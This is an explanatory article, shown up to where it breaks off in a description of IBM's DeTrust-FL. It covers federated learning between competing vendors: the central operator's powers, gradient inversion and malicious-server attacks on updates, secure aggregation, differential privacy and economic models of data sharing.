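# Federated learning without a trusted operator: why competing vendors may want decentralised training, and what it changes

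## What is federated learning, and what does the central server do?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on several parties' data while each party keeps its own data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough. Participants can be phones or whole organisations, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls "devices or entities" in *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025).

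Five researchers at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which they posted in February 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. They had phones in mind. What people type and photograph would help to train a keyboard or a photo app, but it includes passwords and private messages, so they proposed to leave it on the phone. They also granted that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". A phone owner has to trust the maker of the keyboard, while a company that trains a model alongside its competitors has to trust whichever organisation runs the server (the operator), which may be one of those competitors.

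### Models, gradients and updates

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A formula that predicts a machine's repair cost from its age might have two parameters. The smallest neural network in the 2016 experiments, which recognised handwritten digits, had 199,210. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model's predictions are close to the answers in the data. The loss is a number measuring how far off the predictions are.

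The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. To lower the loss, the training program moves every parameter a small step against its gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla F(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $F$ for the loss on the data at hand, $\nabla F$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. If a parameter's gradient is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.4. Training repeats this step many times.

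Each participant sends the server a model update, which can be the new parameters, the difference between the new and old parameters, or the gradient. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as interchangeable, which is strictly true only when each participant takes a single training step before sending its update.

### One round of federated averaging

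The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, federated averaging, remains among the most popular in practice. A round goes like this:

1. The server selects the participants for the round.
2. It sends them the current model and a training program.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own records, usually for many gradient steps.
4. Each participant returns its update.
5. The server averages the updates, and the result becomes the new shared model.

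If all $K$ participants take part and send back their new parameters, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is participant $k$'s model after its local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of records it holds, and $n$ is the total number of records. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the participant's aggregation weight.

Participants take many local steps to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed between 10 and 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which everyone reports after each gradient step. They also tested whether averaging two neural networks produces a useful model, by training two digit-recognising models on separate sets of 600 images. The average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model when both had started from the same parameters, but it was a bad model when they had started from different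 random ones. Federated averaging therefore depends on step 2, in which everyone begins the round from the same copy of the model, usually supplied by the server.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose three vendors with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records train a model together. One parameter starts the round at 3, and local training moves it to 2 at the first vendor, 4 at the second and 5 at the third.

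| Vendor | Records | Value after local training | Weight by records | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| B | 3,000 | 4 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| C | 6,000 | 5 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | | 4.4 | 3.67 |

Weighting by records gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4. Equal weights give (2 + 4 + 5) / 3, or about 3.67. Sending differences from the starting value of 3, instead of the parameters themselves, gives the same result. The differences are −1, +1 and +2, their average weighted by records is +1.4, and 3 + 1.4 = 4.4.

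Gabrielli and colleagues list both weightings as ordinary settings, and both are valid. Weighting by records is meant to minimise the average loss per record, so the model favours vendor C's customers. Equal weighting is meant to minimise the average loss per vendor, so each of A's records counts six times as much as each of C's. Whoever sets the weights changes the model, so A and C have good reason to disagree about them, and mathematics can't settle that disagreement.

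### Many phones, or a few organisations

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of federation, cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation has a million to ten billion phones or similar devices, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. The server does not address phones by name, each phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out. A cross-silo federation has 2 to 100 organisations, which know one another by name. They are nearly always online, and the same ones can take part in every round.

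Only the phone federations have a long production record. Google has used the method for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri and for its own keyboard. In each case one company writes the software, runs the server and ships the result, and the phone owner's main power is to opt out.

Google has since moved away from the 2016 design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Only approved programs running inside protected hardware on Google's servers can decrypt the data. An English keyboard model took three weeks to train this way, compared with two months for the previous production model. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones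 in 38 days, while the new one gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Whether this still counts as federated learning depends on the definition. Kairouz and colleagues' 2019 definition requires raw data to stay with the participant. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition and instead requires that participants control which computations may use their data.

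The older sense still fits federated learning between organisations, which usually use it to keep their records in place. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives the standard reason from medicine: there may be many patients, but their records sit in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them. In *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform describes a national service of this kind that it is developing.

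*Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer* shows what participants in a small federation of this sort can expect to gain. Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained one model on Danish and Norwegian registry data and scored it by how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The federated model scored 0.805 on Danish patients and 0.791 on Norwegian ones. A model trained only on Danish data scored practically the same (0.806 and 0.791), so Denmark got no measurable improvement from taking part. A model trained only on Norwegian data did worse than the federated one on Danish patients (0.784) and slightly better on Norwegian ones (0.802), though the margins of error for the Norwegian patients overlap.

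Banks may have more to gain, because each sees only some kinds of fraud. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five financial institutions and found that the shared model improved mainly by learning fraud types that a single institution had not seen. They used synthetic payments and gave each institution the same amount of data, and they say the approach must be tested on real transactions before production use.

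Like the hospitals and the banks, competing vendors are few, and they can negotiate or withdraw. But as Kairouz and colleagues point out, a vendor may worry that its data will improve a rival's product while the rival contributes less. Plain averaging assumes that the vendors record the same kinds of facts about different customers, so that they can all train the same model. Two companies that hold different facts about the same customers need other protocols.

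### What the operator decides

The server is a machine that follows instructions, and the operator writes them. In the usual design the instructions settle at least six things:

- Who takes part. If the operator leaves vendor C out of the round in the example, the parameter comes to 3.5 instead of 4.4.
- The aggregation weights, with the effect shown above.
- The schedule, which covers the number of rounds, the amount of local training in each, and the deadline for updates. Servers often drop late updates once enough have arrived, so a vendor with slow machines can lose its influence without anyone having intended it.
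- When to stop. In the account that Kairouz and colleagues give, training runs until the engineer who is monitoring it decides to end it.
- Which version counts. Every round produces a new model, and engineers commonly train several variants and then pick one.
- Who receives the result. Some researchers propose to give each participant a model whose quality matches its contribution, which means that the operator would hand different models to different vendors.

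A contract can fix all six in advance, but it is hard to check that the server has kept to it, because a participant ordinarily sees only its own update and the model that comes back. Daly and colleagues, drawing on their experience at Google, wrote in 2024 that existing systems offered little means of verifying what happens on the server.

### Curious parties and malicious ones

Security researchers sort the parties by what they might do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it receives. Daly and colleagues explain that such an attacker cannot put new code on the server but may keep every message and analyse it later. A malicious party may also break the protocol. A malicious operator could change the weights, send one vendor a doctored model, or invent participants to isolate a real one's update. Participants can also be curious or malicious.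 One that may send anything at all, whether through fault or malice, is usually called a Byzantine participant.

A participant sees only the shared model, in the rounds it joins, whereas the server receives every participant's update in every round. An update can reveal a lot. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model in which each parameter corresponds to one word, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. Updates from larger networks are harder to interpret this way, but attacks on them also exist. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the updates, is meant to prevent the server from seeing individual ones.

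Among competitors, the curious operator is probably the more likely worry, because it does what it promised and the others have no violation to detect.

### Differential privacy

Hiding the updates does not make the finished model harmless, since a model can itself carry traces of the records behind it. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on those traces. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

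$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[A(D') \in S]$$

The inequality has to hold in both directions, so adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, and someone who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether the record was included. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7, so a result that had a 1% chance without the record has at most a 2.7% chance with it. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny constant, $\delta$, to the right-hand side. Training usually meets the condition by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but usually makes the model less accurate.

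The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, so the label alone is not very informative. By 2024 Google had launched more than thirty keyboard models with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69. The corresponding factor, $e^\varepsilon$, ranges from about 2.7 to roughly 880,000, and at the high end the formal guarantee rules out very little.

On phones, the guarantee usually hides everything one user contributed. A vendor might want the same for its whole dataset, so that rivals could not tell from the model what it had put in. Hiding one customer among 10,000 takes modest noise, but hiding vendor B among three vendors takes noise on the scale of B's entire contribution, which would destroy most of what the shared model had learned.

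If the operator is responsible for adding the noise, the guarantee holds only if it actually does so, an assumption that Daly and colleagues state openly for the keyboard models. If each participant adds its own noise before sending anything, nobody has to trust the server, but the noise accumulates and reduces accuracy. The deployments of this local kind that Kairouz and colleagues cite all relied on very large numbers of users to average the noise away, up to a billion reports in one case at Snap, whereas a federation of three vendors has only three participants.

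## Why might competing vendors refuse a central server?

A vendor might stay out of a federation because it distrusts whoever would run the server, or because it does not want its competitors to have a better model. Decentralised training can help only with distrust of the operator, so the case for it depends on how often that distrust is what keeps vendors out.

### What a rival could do with the server

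If C, the largest of the three vendors in the earlier example, runs the server, A and B would probably worry most that C will read their updates. C might recover some of their customers' records. It might also learn less detailed but more useful information, such as which kinds of customer A serves or that B has started to collect data on a new product.

C could also change the aggregation weights in its own favour. If it credited itself with 12,000 records instead of 6,000, the parameter in the example would be 4.625 instead of 4.4, and the model would suit C's customers a little better.

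C could also take the cruder step of excluding A, either by expelling it or by setting a deadline that A's machines cannot meet. A would then lose all later improvements to the model, while B and C would keep whatever it had already learned from A's records.

C also sees every version of the model first, so it could keep the best one for its own products and send out an older one, or license the model to a company outside the federation. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, point out that whoever controls the server may also have a say over intellectual property and commercial use.

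Lock-in takes longer to appear. After a few years, A's product may depend on a model that only C's server can update. C can then change the membership terms, knowing that leaving would be expensive for A.

C might also fail. If its server breaks down or it goes bankrupt, training stops for everyone. A and B's products keep working with the last model they received, but that model gradually goes out of date.

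Finally, the server has to be in some country. A court there might order C to hand over what it holds, and A's own regulator might forbid A to send updates abroad. In *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training*, Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani (2026) think official protocols and geopolitics may make a single server unworkable for hospitals in several countries. They propose one server per region, with each server averaging its model with those of neighbouring servers.

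A contract can forbid most of this, and A and B could sue if they found out that C had broken it. Reading is the hardest to police because it leaves no visible sign. How much A and B should worry depends on what C could extract.

### How to recover a record from an update

Gradient inversion means working backwards from an update to the records behind it. In the simplest case it takes one division. Suppose the model begins with a unit that adds up two inputs, a machine's age and its daily hours of use:

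$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Let $\delta$ be the rate at which the loss $L$ rises as $y$ grows. The gradient for each weight is then $\delta$ times the matching input, and the gradient for $b$ is just $\delta$. Dividing one by the other gives back the input:

$$x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial w_j}{\partial L / \partial b}$$

If the machine is 3 years old and runs 5 hours a day, and $\delta$ is 0.2, the vendor sends the gradients 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. The server divides the first two by the third and gets 3 and 5, the exact record.

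Division no longer recovers the record when a second one is added. If the second machine is 7 years old and runs 1 hour a day, with a $\delta$ of 0.1, the summed gradients are 1.3, 1.1 and 0.3. Dividing the first two by the third gives about 4.3 and 3.7, which match neither machine. The set of records used in one gradient step is called a batch, and larger batches usually make the individual records harder to recover.

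For deeper models the server has to guess. It invents a record, computes the gradient that this record would have produced, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the invention until the two match:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; d\big(\nabla L(x),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient the vendor sent, $d$ measures the distance between two gradients, and $R$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises implausible guesses. For photographs, $R$ is usually smaller when neighbouring pixels are similar. Business tables have no such pattern to exploit, but a short row has fewer numbers to guess.

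Researchers first demonstrated this attack on small networks in 2019. They have since extended it to larger batches, to information that builds up over several rounds, and to text from language models, according to the literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

### Tests under realistic conditions

Many of the early demonstrations used conditions that favoured the attacker. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, varied those conditions while testing a standard version of the attack on sets of 64 images. Reconstructions got worse with larger batches, sharper images, deeper networks and better-trained models. The attack did worse on a single image with a 50-layer network than on batches of 64 with an 18-layer one. Reconstructions were also poor under ordinary federated averaging,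 where participants train for several steps before reporting, even when the server knew the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested attacks under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. In their main tests, each update came from one image and one training step, the server knew the image's label, and there was no secure aggregation. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch turned that picture almost entirely into noise. The attacks failed completely on three object-detection models trained in the normal way. The researchers conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned models.

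Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, so they have an interest in that answer. But they published their attack code, and Guo and colleagues, who are all based at universities, came to a similar view. The limits of the tests are a bigger concern, because Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and studied only vision models. They also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they successfully attacked.

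The reassuring findings also apply better to a neutral operator than to a competitor. Some attacks require a generative model or a dataset that resembles the victim's data. Valadi and colleagues exclude these attacks, partly because a server may not have such knowledge, and Guo and colleagues call the requirement hard to meet in practice. But a rival that sells to the same kind of customer can easily meet it. This advantage may not be decisive, since Guo and colleagues found that one such attack gave unsatisfactory results even with well-matched data.

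The attacks are also still improving. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) targets vision models that participants adapt by training a small set of added parameters, a popular method called low-rank adaptation that takes little compute. The study measures reconstructions by their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a 10-point increase means a tenth of the squared error. With batches of four images, a new technique raised an existing attack's PSNR from 12.10 to 20.97, which corresponds to a nearly eightfold reduction in squared error. The gains were smaller with batches of 16 and 32.

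So if C only reads the updates it receives, it will probably recover few complete records from a modern model trained with ordinary batches and several local steps. That is somewhat reassuring for A's customers but less so for A, because Valadi and colleagues leave open whether updates still reveal general properties of a dataset, and a competitor may care more about A's customer base as a whole than about any one customer.

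### A server that sends an altered model

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robbing the Fed* that an operator who breaks the rules can alter the model the server sends out so that the updates contain exact copies of the data.

The server adds a layer near the start of the model. Every unit in this layer measures the same quantity, such as the brightness of an image, but each responds only to images above its own cut-off. Suppose a batch holds three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the units have cut-offs at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first unit's gradient mixes all three images, and the second's mixes only the two brighter ones. When the server subtracts the second gradient from the first, the brighter images cancel and only the darkest is left. The division from the machine example then recovers that image exactly.

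The same works for any image that is alone between two cut-offs (in its "bin"). The server needs only a rough estimate of how brightness varies in the participants' data, which a rival could get from its own data. The method isn't specific to images, so it should also work on tables and text.

Fowl and colleagues used the attack with 128 bins to recover most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly, with an average PSNR of 75.75. The best earlier attack had reached 12.93 on a batch of eight. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 bins, they recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images, depending on the dataset.

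A second version of the attack aims to recover a single record from a very large batch. It recovered an exact copy of one photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs, while adding only about 1% to the number of parameters. By the paper's calculation, an operator who chooses the bin size well can expect to recover one record from every four batches, whatever the batch size. Several local training steps make the attack harder, but a modified version still produced identifiable copies about 70% of the time when 64 images were spread over eight steps.

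Secure aggregation does not stop this attack, because the attack works on summed updates. It does hide which participant a record came from, which protects participants when there are millions of phones. But if C recovers a record that is not its own, the record must belong to A or B, and a product name or serial number could reveal which.

Fowl and colleagues think A and B would find the attack difficult to notice, even if they inspected the parameters by hand. The extra layer can behave normally for months until the server sends the malicious values in a single round, and if the model already has a suitable layer, the server doesn't need to add one. Guo and colleagues, however, consider such attacks easy to detect and therefore impractical, and they advise participants to check the structure and parameters of every model they receive.

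The attack is a serious danger mainly to vendors that do not inspect the models they receive. Phone owners do not inspect models, but a vendor has engineers, can agree the model's structure in advance and can test each version before training on it. C would also be risking a lawsuit and its reputation for a few records.

### Who ends up running the server

Technical papers rarely discuss who the operator should be. Barbereau and colleagues put the question to practitioners. Two of the three researchers discussed it in a workshop at a power systems conference in Budapest in September 2024. They then interviewed specialists and revised their ideas with them. In total, they consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy.

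The result is a framework with three layers, which the founders of a federation would work through in roughly this order:

- The data market. Do the participants cooperate, as research hospitals do, or do they guard their data from one another?
- The infrastructure. Will a central server combine the updates, or will the participants do it among themselves? A trusted third party with no stake in the model could also host the server.
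- The ownership. Who holds the rights to the trained model, and who shares in the benefits?

The answers lead to an "archetype", a type of organisation that runs the training. Barbereau and colleagues observed two in real use. In a consortium, found mainly in health care, independent organisations share decisions and rights. In the in-house archetype, one company controls everything, as Google does with its keyboard. The researchers expect to see others, including joint ventures that sell the model, neutral operators such as a central bank or market regulator, and, more speculatively, organisations governed by software rules.

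They present in-house federated learning as the type for competitive markets. But in the Google keyboard example, the participants are the phones of Google's own users, so we can learn little from it about competing companies that want a joint model.

Barbereau and colleagues say that whoever starts a collaboration typically controls it. The initiator largely decides how the federation is governed and how its members relate to one another. They add that a commercial initiator might use this position to lock the others in, and that it could do so by weakening or removing the coordinating organisation. If they are right, removing the server does not by itself remove a dominant member.

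They also expect disputes over late joiners. A model's accuracy levels off as members join, so the founders may argue that newcomers contribute less and deserve less, and someone has to set the terms for joining.

This commentary acknowledges that it has little evidence. The workshop took place at one conference, the framework depends on the authors' reading of what people told them, and there were few mature applications to try it on. All three authors also work on federated-learning projects. The commentary is a sensible list of the choices founders face, but it cannot show how often companies reject a central server or what they choose instead.

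### Why an honest operator may not be enough

Suppose a perfectly trustworthy outsider runs the server. C may still say no, because a shared model would also improve A's and B's products.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, worked out when a firm gains from such an arrangement. In their model each firm uses machine learning to cut its costs. With $n$ records, the expected cost of producing one unit is

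$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfect model, $b$ sets how much a better model can save, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A low $\beta$ means a hard task, on which extra data goes on helping for longer. Another number, $\gamma$, measures how interchangeable the products are. It is 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for near-identical ones.

Two firms either pool all their data or share nothing, and then each decides how much to produce. Firm $i$ earns more by pooling with firm $j$ if

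$$(2-\gamma)\left(n_i^{-\beta} - (n_i+n_j)^{-\beta}\right) > \gamma\left(n_j^{-\beta} - n_i^{-\beta}\right)$$

The left side reflects how far firm $i$'s own costs would fall. The right side reflects the cost advantage over $j$ that it would give up. A smaller firm has no advantage to lose, so it always wants to pool. A larger one may not. Putting the three vendors' numbers into the formula gives the highest $\gamma$ at which C would still agree:

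| C's possible partner | Easier task (β = 1) | Harder task (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| B, with 3,000 records | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A, with 1,000 records | 0.06 | 0.10 |

C would pool with B if their products were fairly different, but with A only if they hardly competed. When the firms compete by setting prices, which is usually fiercer, their products must differ even more for them to pool. In simulations with three and four firms, Tsoy and Konstantinov again found smaller coalitions when products were more alike or tasks were easier.

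They also model two firms bargaining over how much data to share. The smaller firm then shares all its data, while the larger one shares only part. With $\gamma$ at 0.8 and the easier task, C would trade about 960 of its 6,000 records for all 3,000 of B's, according to their approximate formula. In a deal with A, it would give about 36 records for A's 1,000.

Federated averaging normally gives every member the same model, so it resembles full pooling, the arrangement a large vendor is most likely to reject. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that firms might turn down federated learning even if they had no privacy concerns. They do not offer their economic model as a guide for any actual company. It assumes all data is of the same kind and leaves out legal limits, training costs and reputation. If C's customers differed from A's, A's records could be worth more to C than one would expect from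 their number.

A newer paper, *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion for firms that compete on the quality of their models and not on price, as search engines and recommendation services often do. It models a firm's profit as its market share multiplied by the chance that a visitor accepts its offer. In this model, if firms can share unequal amounts of data, there is always a deal that leaves all of them better off.

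The recommended deal gives the largest firm everyone's data and the other firms just enough to improve by the same proportion. Suppose the largest firm, C, makes offers that succeed 60% of the time, while A's succeed 30% of the time. If the combined data raises C's rate to 72%, A receives enough to reach 36%. Both improve by a fifth, and their relative market shares stay the same. If each extra record helps less than the one before, no firm can gain by understating how much data it has.

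Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the deal on hotel bookings from Expedia, divided among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%. The gain was smallest for two firms of very unequal size with an easy prediction task, which is also the case where Tsoy and Konstantinov expect firms to refuse. The test assumed no other firms in the market, so the whole gain came from visitors who would otherwise have booked nothing. Firms would have less gain to share in markets where better models mostly move customers from one seller to another.

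Someone also has to administer the deal. In their account, every firm sends a copy of its data to a trusted central body, which passes on the agreed amounts. Vendors that use federated learning because they cannot hand over raw data could not do this. They could try to achieve a similar effect by giving smaller members weaker models, but somebody would have to decide how much weaker, and C would want that job. An unequal deal may therefore persuade the large vendor to join but make it even harder to agree on an operator.

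### How much refusal is on record?

Papers that propose serverless training usually take it for granted that competing vendors would refuse a central server. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that no single entity is universally trusted to coordinate a federation of several organisations, for regulatory, competitive and jurisdictional reasons, but it gives no example of a company that refused. Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani say only that a single international server "may not be feasible".

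The experts whom Barbereau and colleagues consulted gave evidence that is closer to companies' own testimony. They described private companies as inherently averse to federated learning because it takes skills that many lack, exposes them to data leaks and predatory behaviour, and at best still requires them to trust an operator. This is second-hand evidence about unnamed companies, and it concerns federated learning in general more than the central server.

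Valadi and colleagues describe one documented case of a project that stopped. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 the national privacy regulator concluded that the model parameters they exchanged might contain sensitive information that an attacker could possibly extract. The providers did not extend the pilot. However, they were not competitors, and the obstacle was the regulator's view of the parameters, not a dispute over who should run the server. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning.

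However, competing drug companies have trained models together, so rivalry does not always prevent a deal. None of these works names a vendor that turned down a federation because a competitor would operate it. Companies seldom announce failed negotiations, so such refusals may well be more common than published accounts show. The motive is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. In the economic models, large vendors would still have a reason to refuse if there were no central server.

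## Can a central server be made safe enough to accept?

Vendors that distrust an operator can keep the central server and limit what its operator can see or do. They can hide individual updates, require their consent for every calculation, divide the work among several servers, use hardware that proves which program it is running, or hire an outsider to run the machine. The case for decentralised training depends on the objections to a central server that these measures don't resolve.

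### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the sum of the updates to average them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to give it only that sum. Each pair of participants secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

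In the three-vendor example, local training moves one parameter to 2 at A, 4 at B and 5 at C. Suppose A and B agree on a mask of 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 10.

| Vendor | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 − 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | −7 + 10 | 7 |
| C | 5 | +3 − 10 | −2 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 11 |

To weight the average by records, each vendor multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it. The server then receives a total of 44,000 and divides it by 10,000 records to get 4.4, as before.

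Real systems draw the masks from a large range and let the sums wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that a masked update looks like noise. Each pair shares only a short secret, from which both can generate masks for millions of parameters. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 73% more data than it would without masks. By the same formula, three vendors would each send about an eighth more.

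The vendors have to be sure whose keys they are using when they agree on their masks. Phones cannot easily check this, so Bonawitz and colleagues let the server pass the keys around, and they accept that a malicious server could impersonate participants. Companies that know one another can exchange keys directly.

### Why three is a small number

Every vendor learns the sum of the updates. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract 2 and 4 from 11 to get C's update, 5. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because they need only their own updates and the sum, which the protocol is supposed to deliver. Exposing one phone's update in a federation of 1,000 would take collusion among the other 999, but with three vendors it takes only two.

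If C runs the server, it needs only B's help to read A's update. Even alone, C can subtract its own update and see the sum of the other two. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) measured how well summing hides individual updates, using a simple network and one image per participant. Reconstructions had a PSNR of 36.5 from a single update, 18.8 from a sum of two, 13.9 from a sum of four and 6.1 from a sum of 32. These conditions favour the attacker, but summing two updates protects them much less than summing 32.

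Small federations also cope badly with dropouts. Suppose C's connection fails after the vendors have agreed on their masks. The server receives 6 and 7, which add up to 13 instead of 6, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. To allow recovery, each participant splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives them to the others. Anyone who collects a set number of shares can rebuild the secret, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. A and B can therefore help the server rebuild C's masks and subtract the surplus 7.

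But if C's message was only late, the server now has both the masked value, −2, and the masks, so it can work out the 5. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each participant add a second, private mask, which it also splits into shares. For any one participant, the others will reveal either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both.

An operator might still try to collect both by telling A that C has dropped out and telling B that it has not. Requiring more shares prevents this. More than half of the shares are enough if the operator follows the protocol, but the threshold rises to two-thirds if the operator lies about dropouts and to four-fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. With three vendors, four-fifths means all three, so none can drop out.

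*LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the general trade-off for this kind of masking, which can withstand $D$ dropouts and $T$ colluders among $N$ participants as long as $N - D > T$. Three vendors could in principle tolerate one dropout and one colluder, but if C drops out, the sum contains only two updates, and A can find B's by subtracting its own. They would do better to cancel the round and repeat it when all three are online, which should be a minor nuisance because they nearly always are.

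### An operator that sends different models

The operator supplies the model on which the vendors train, so it can influence their updates before they mask them. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose C is the operator and wants A's update. It sends A the normal model and B a sabotaged one that always produces a gradient of zero. The masks cancel in the sum, and C subtracts its own contribution, leaving A's gradient. The attack takes one round, works with any number of participants, and would succeed even against a flawless secure aggregation protocol.

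B could easily notice that its gradient was zero throughout, although A would see nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a less noticeable version that tampers with as few as two parameters out of millions. Those parameters receive a non-zero gradient only in A's copy, and only if a particular record is in the batch. In tests on three sets of small images, the attack never missed a record that was present, and it was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images. Its errors were false alarms, usually caused by similar images. A rival could use the method to find out whether A has a particular customer, or a particular kind of customer.

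The remedy is to make sure everyone trains on the same model. Vendors can send one another a signed fingerprint of the model they received and stop if the fingerprints differ. Pasquini and colleagues think the extra round of messages is a heavy burden for phones, which often join and drop out, but it would be a very small one for three companies. Alternatively, each pair can compute its masks from both its shared secret and the model. If A and B have different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets noise.

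Designers still take this threat seriously. In *NOMAI* (2026), the committees that do the computing first check that they all received the same model, and abort if they did not. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) likewise warns that hiding updates from a curious server does not guarantee that the server behaves consistently. Comparing fingerprints does nothing against an operator that sends everyone the same malicious model, as in *Robbing the Fed*, so the vendors still have to inspect the model they receive.

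### An operator that compares many rounds

An operator may also learn individual updates by combining sums from different rounds. Suppose a different vendor is absent from each of three rounds, and each vendor's update stays the same. The sums are 6 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result gives 2, which is A's update.

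Lam and colleagues extended this idea to large federations. Their operator repeatedly sends out the same model, so that the updates change little between rounds. The operator doesn't know who took part in which round, but has logs showing how often each participant trained over a stretch of, say, ten rounds. Their program uses the summed updates and the logs to work out who took part in each round, and then calculates the individual updates. On artificial data, it reconstructed participation perfectly for as many as 1,024 participants. With 100 participants training a small image classifier by federated averaging, it still succeeded in most settings, although the updates varied from round to round.

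Pasquini and colleagues object that the attack cannot work on large phone federations, where a phone will probably take part only once. Vendors take part repeatedly, and the operator knows exactly when, which should make the attack easier. However, it works only if participation varies between rounds. If all three vendors join every round, every sum includes all three vendors' updates, and subtracting one sum from another cannot separate them. Cancelling any round that a vendor misses therefore defeats this attack too.

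### Making the calculation depend on consent

Masks hide the updates, but they do not stop an operator from reporting a false total. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, Bottoni, Zizzo and Trombetta (2025) attach cryptographic tags to the updates so that participants can check the result, and show that this works for networks with millions of parameters. Three vendors can also use a cruder check, in which the server forwards the masked numbers (6, 7 and −2) and each vendor adds them up itself.

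Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues (2022), in *DeTrust-FL*, go further and let the vendors decide which sum the operator may compute. Their system, built at IBM, keeps a single server and works as follows:

1. The operator proposes a table that gives every vendor's weight in every round.
2. Each vendor checks its own weights, the number of other participants, and whether the attendance pattern would allow individual updates to be worked out. The table changes until everyone accepts it.
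3. Each vendor uses its secret key to produce a fragment of a decryption key for each round.
4. During training, each vendor encrypts its update and labels it with the round number.
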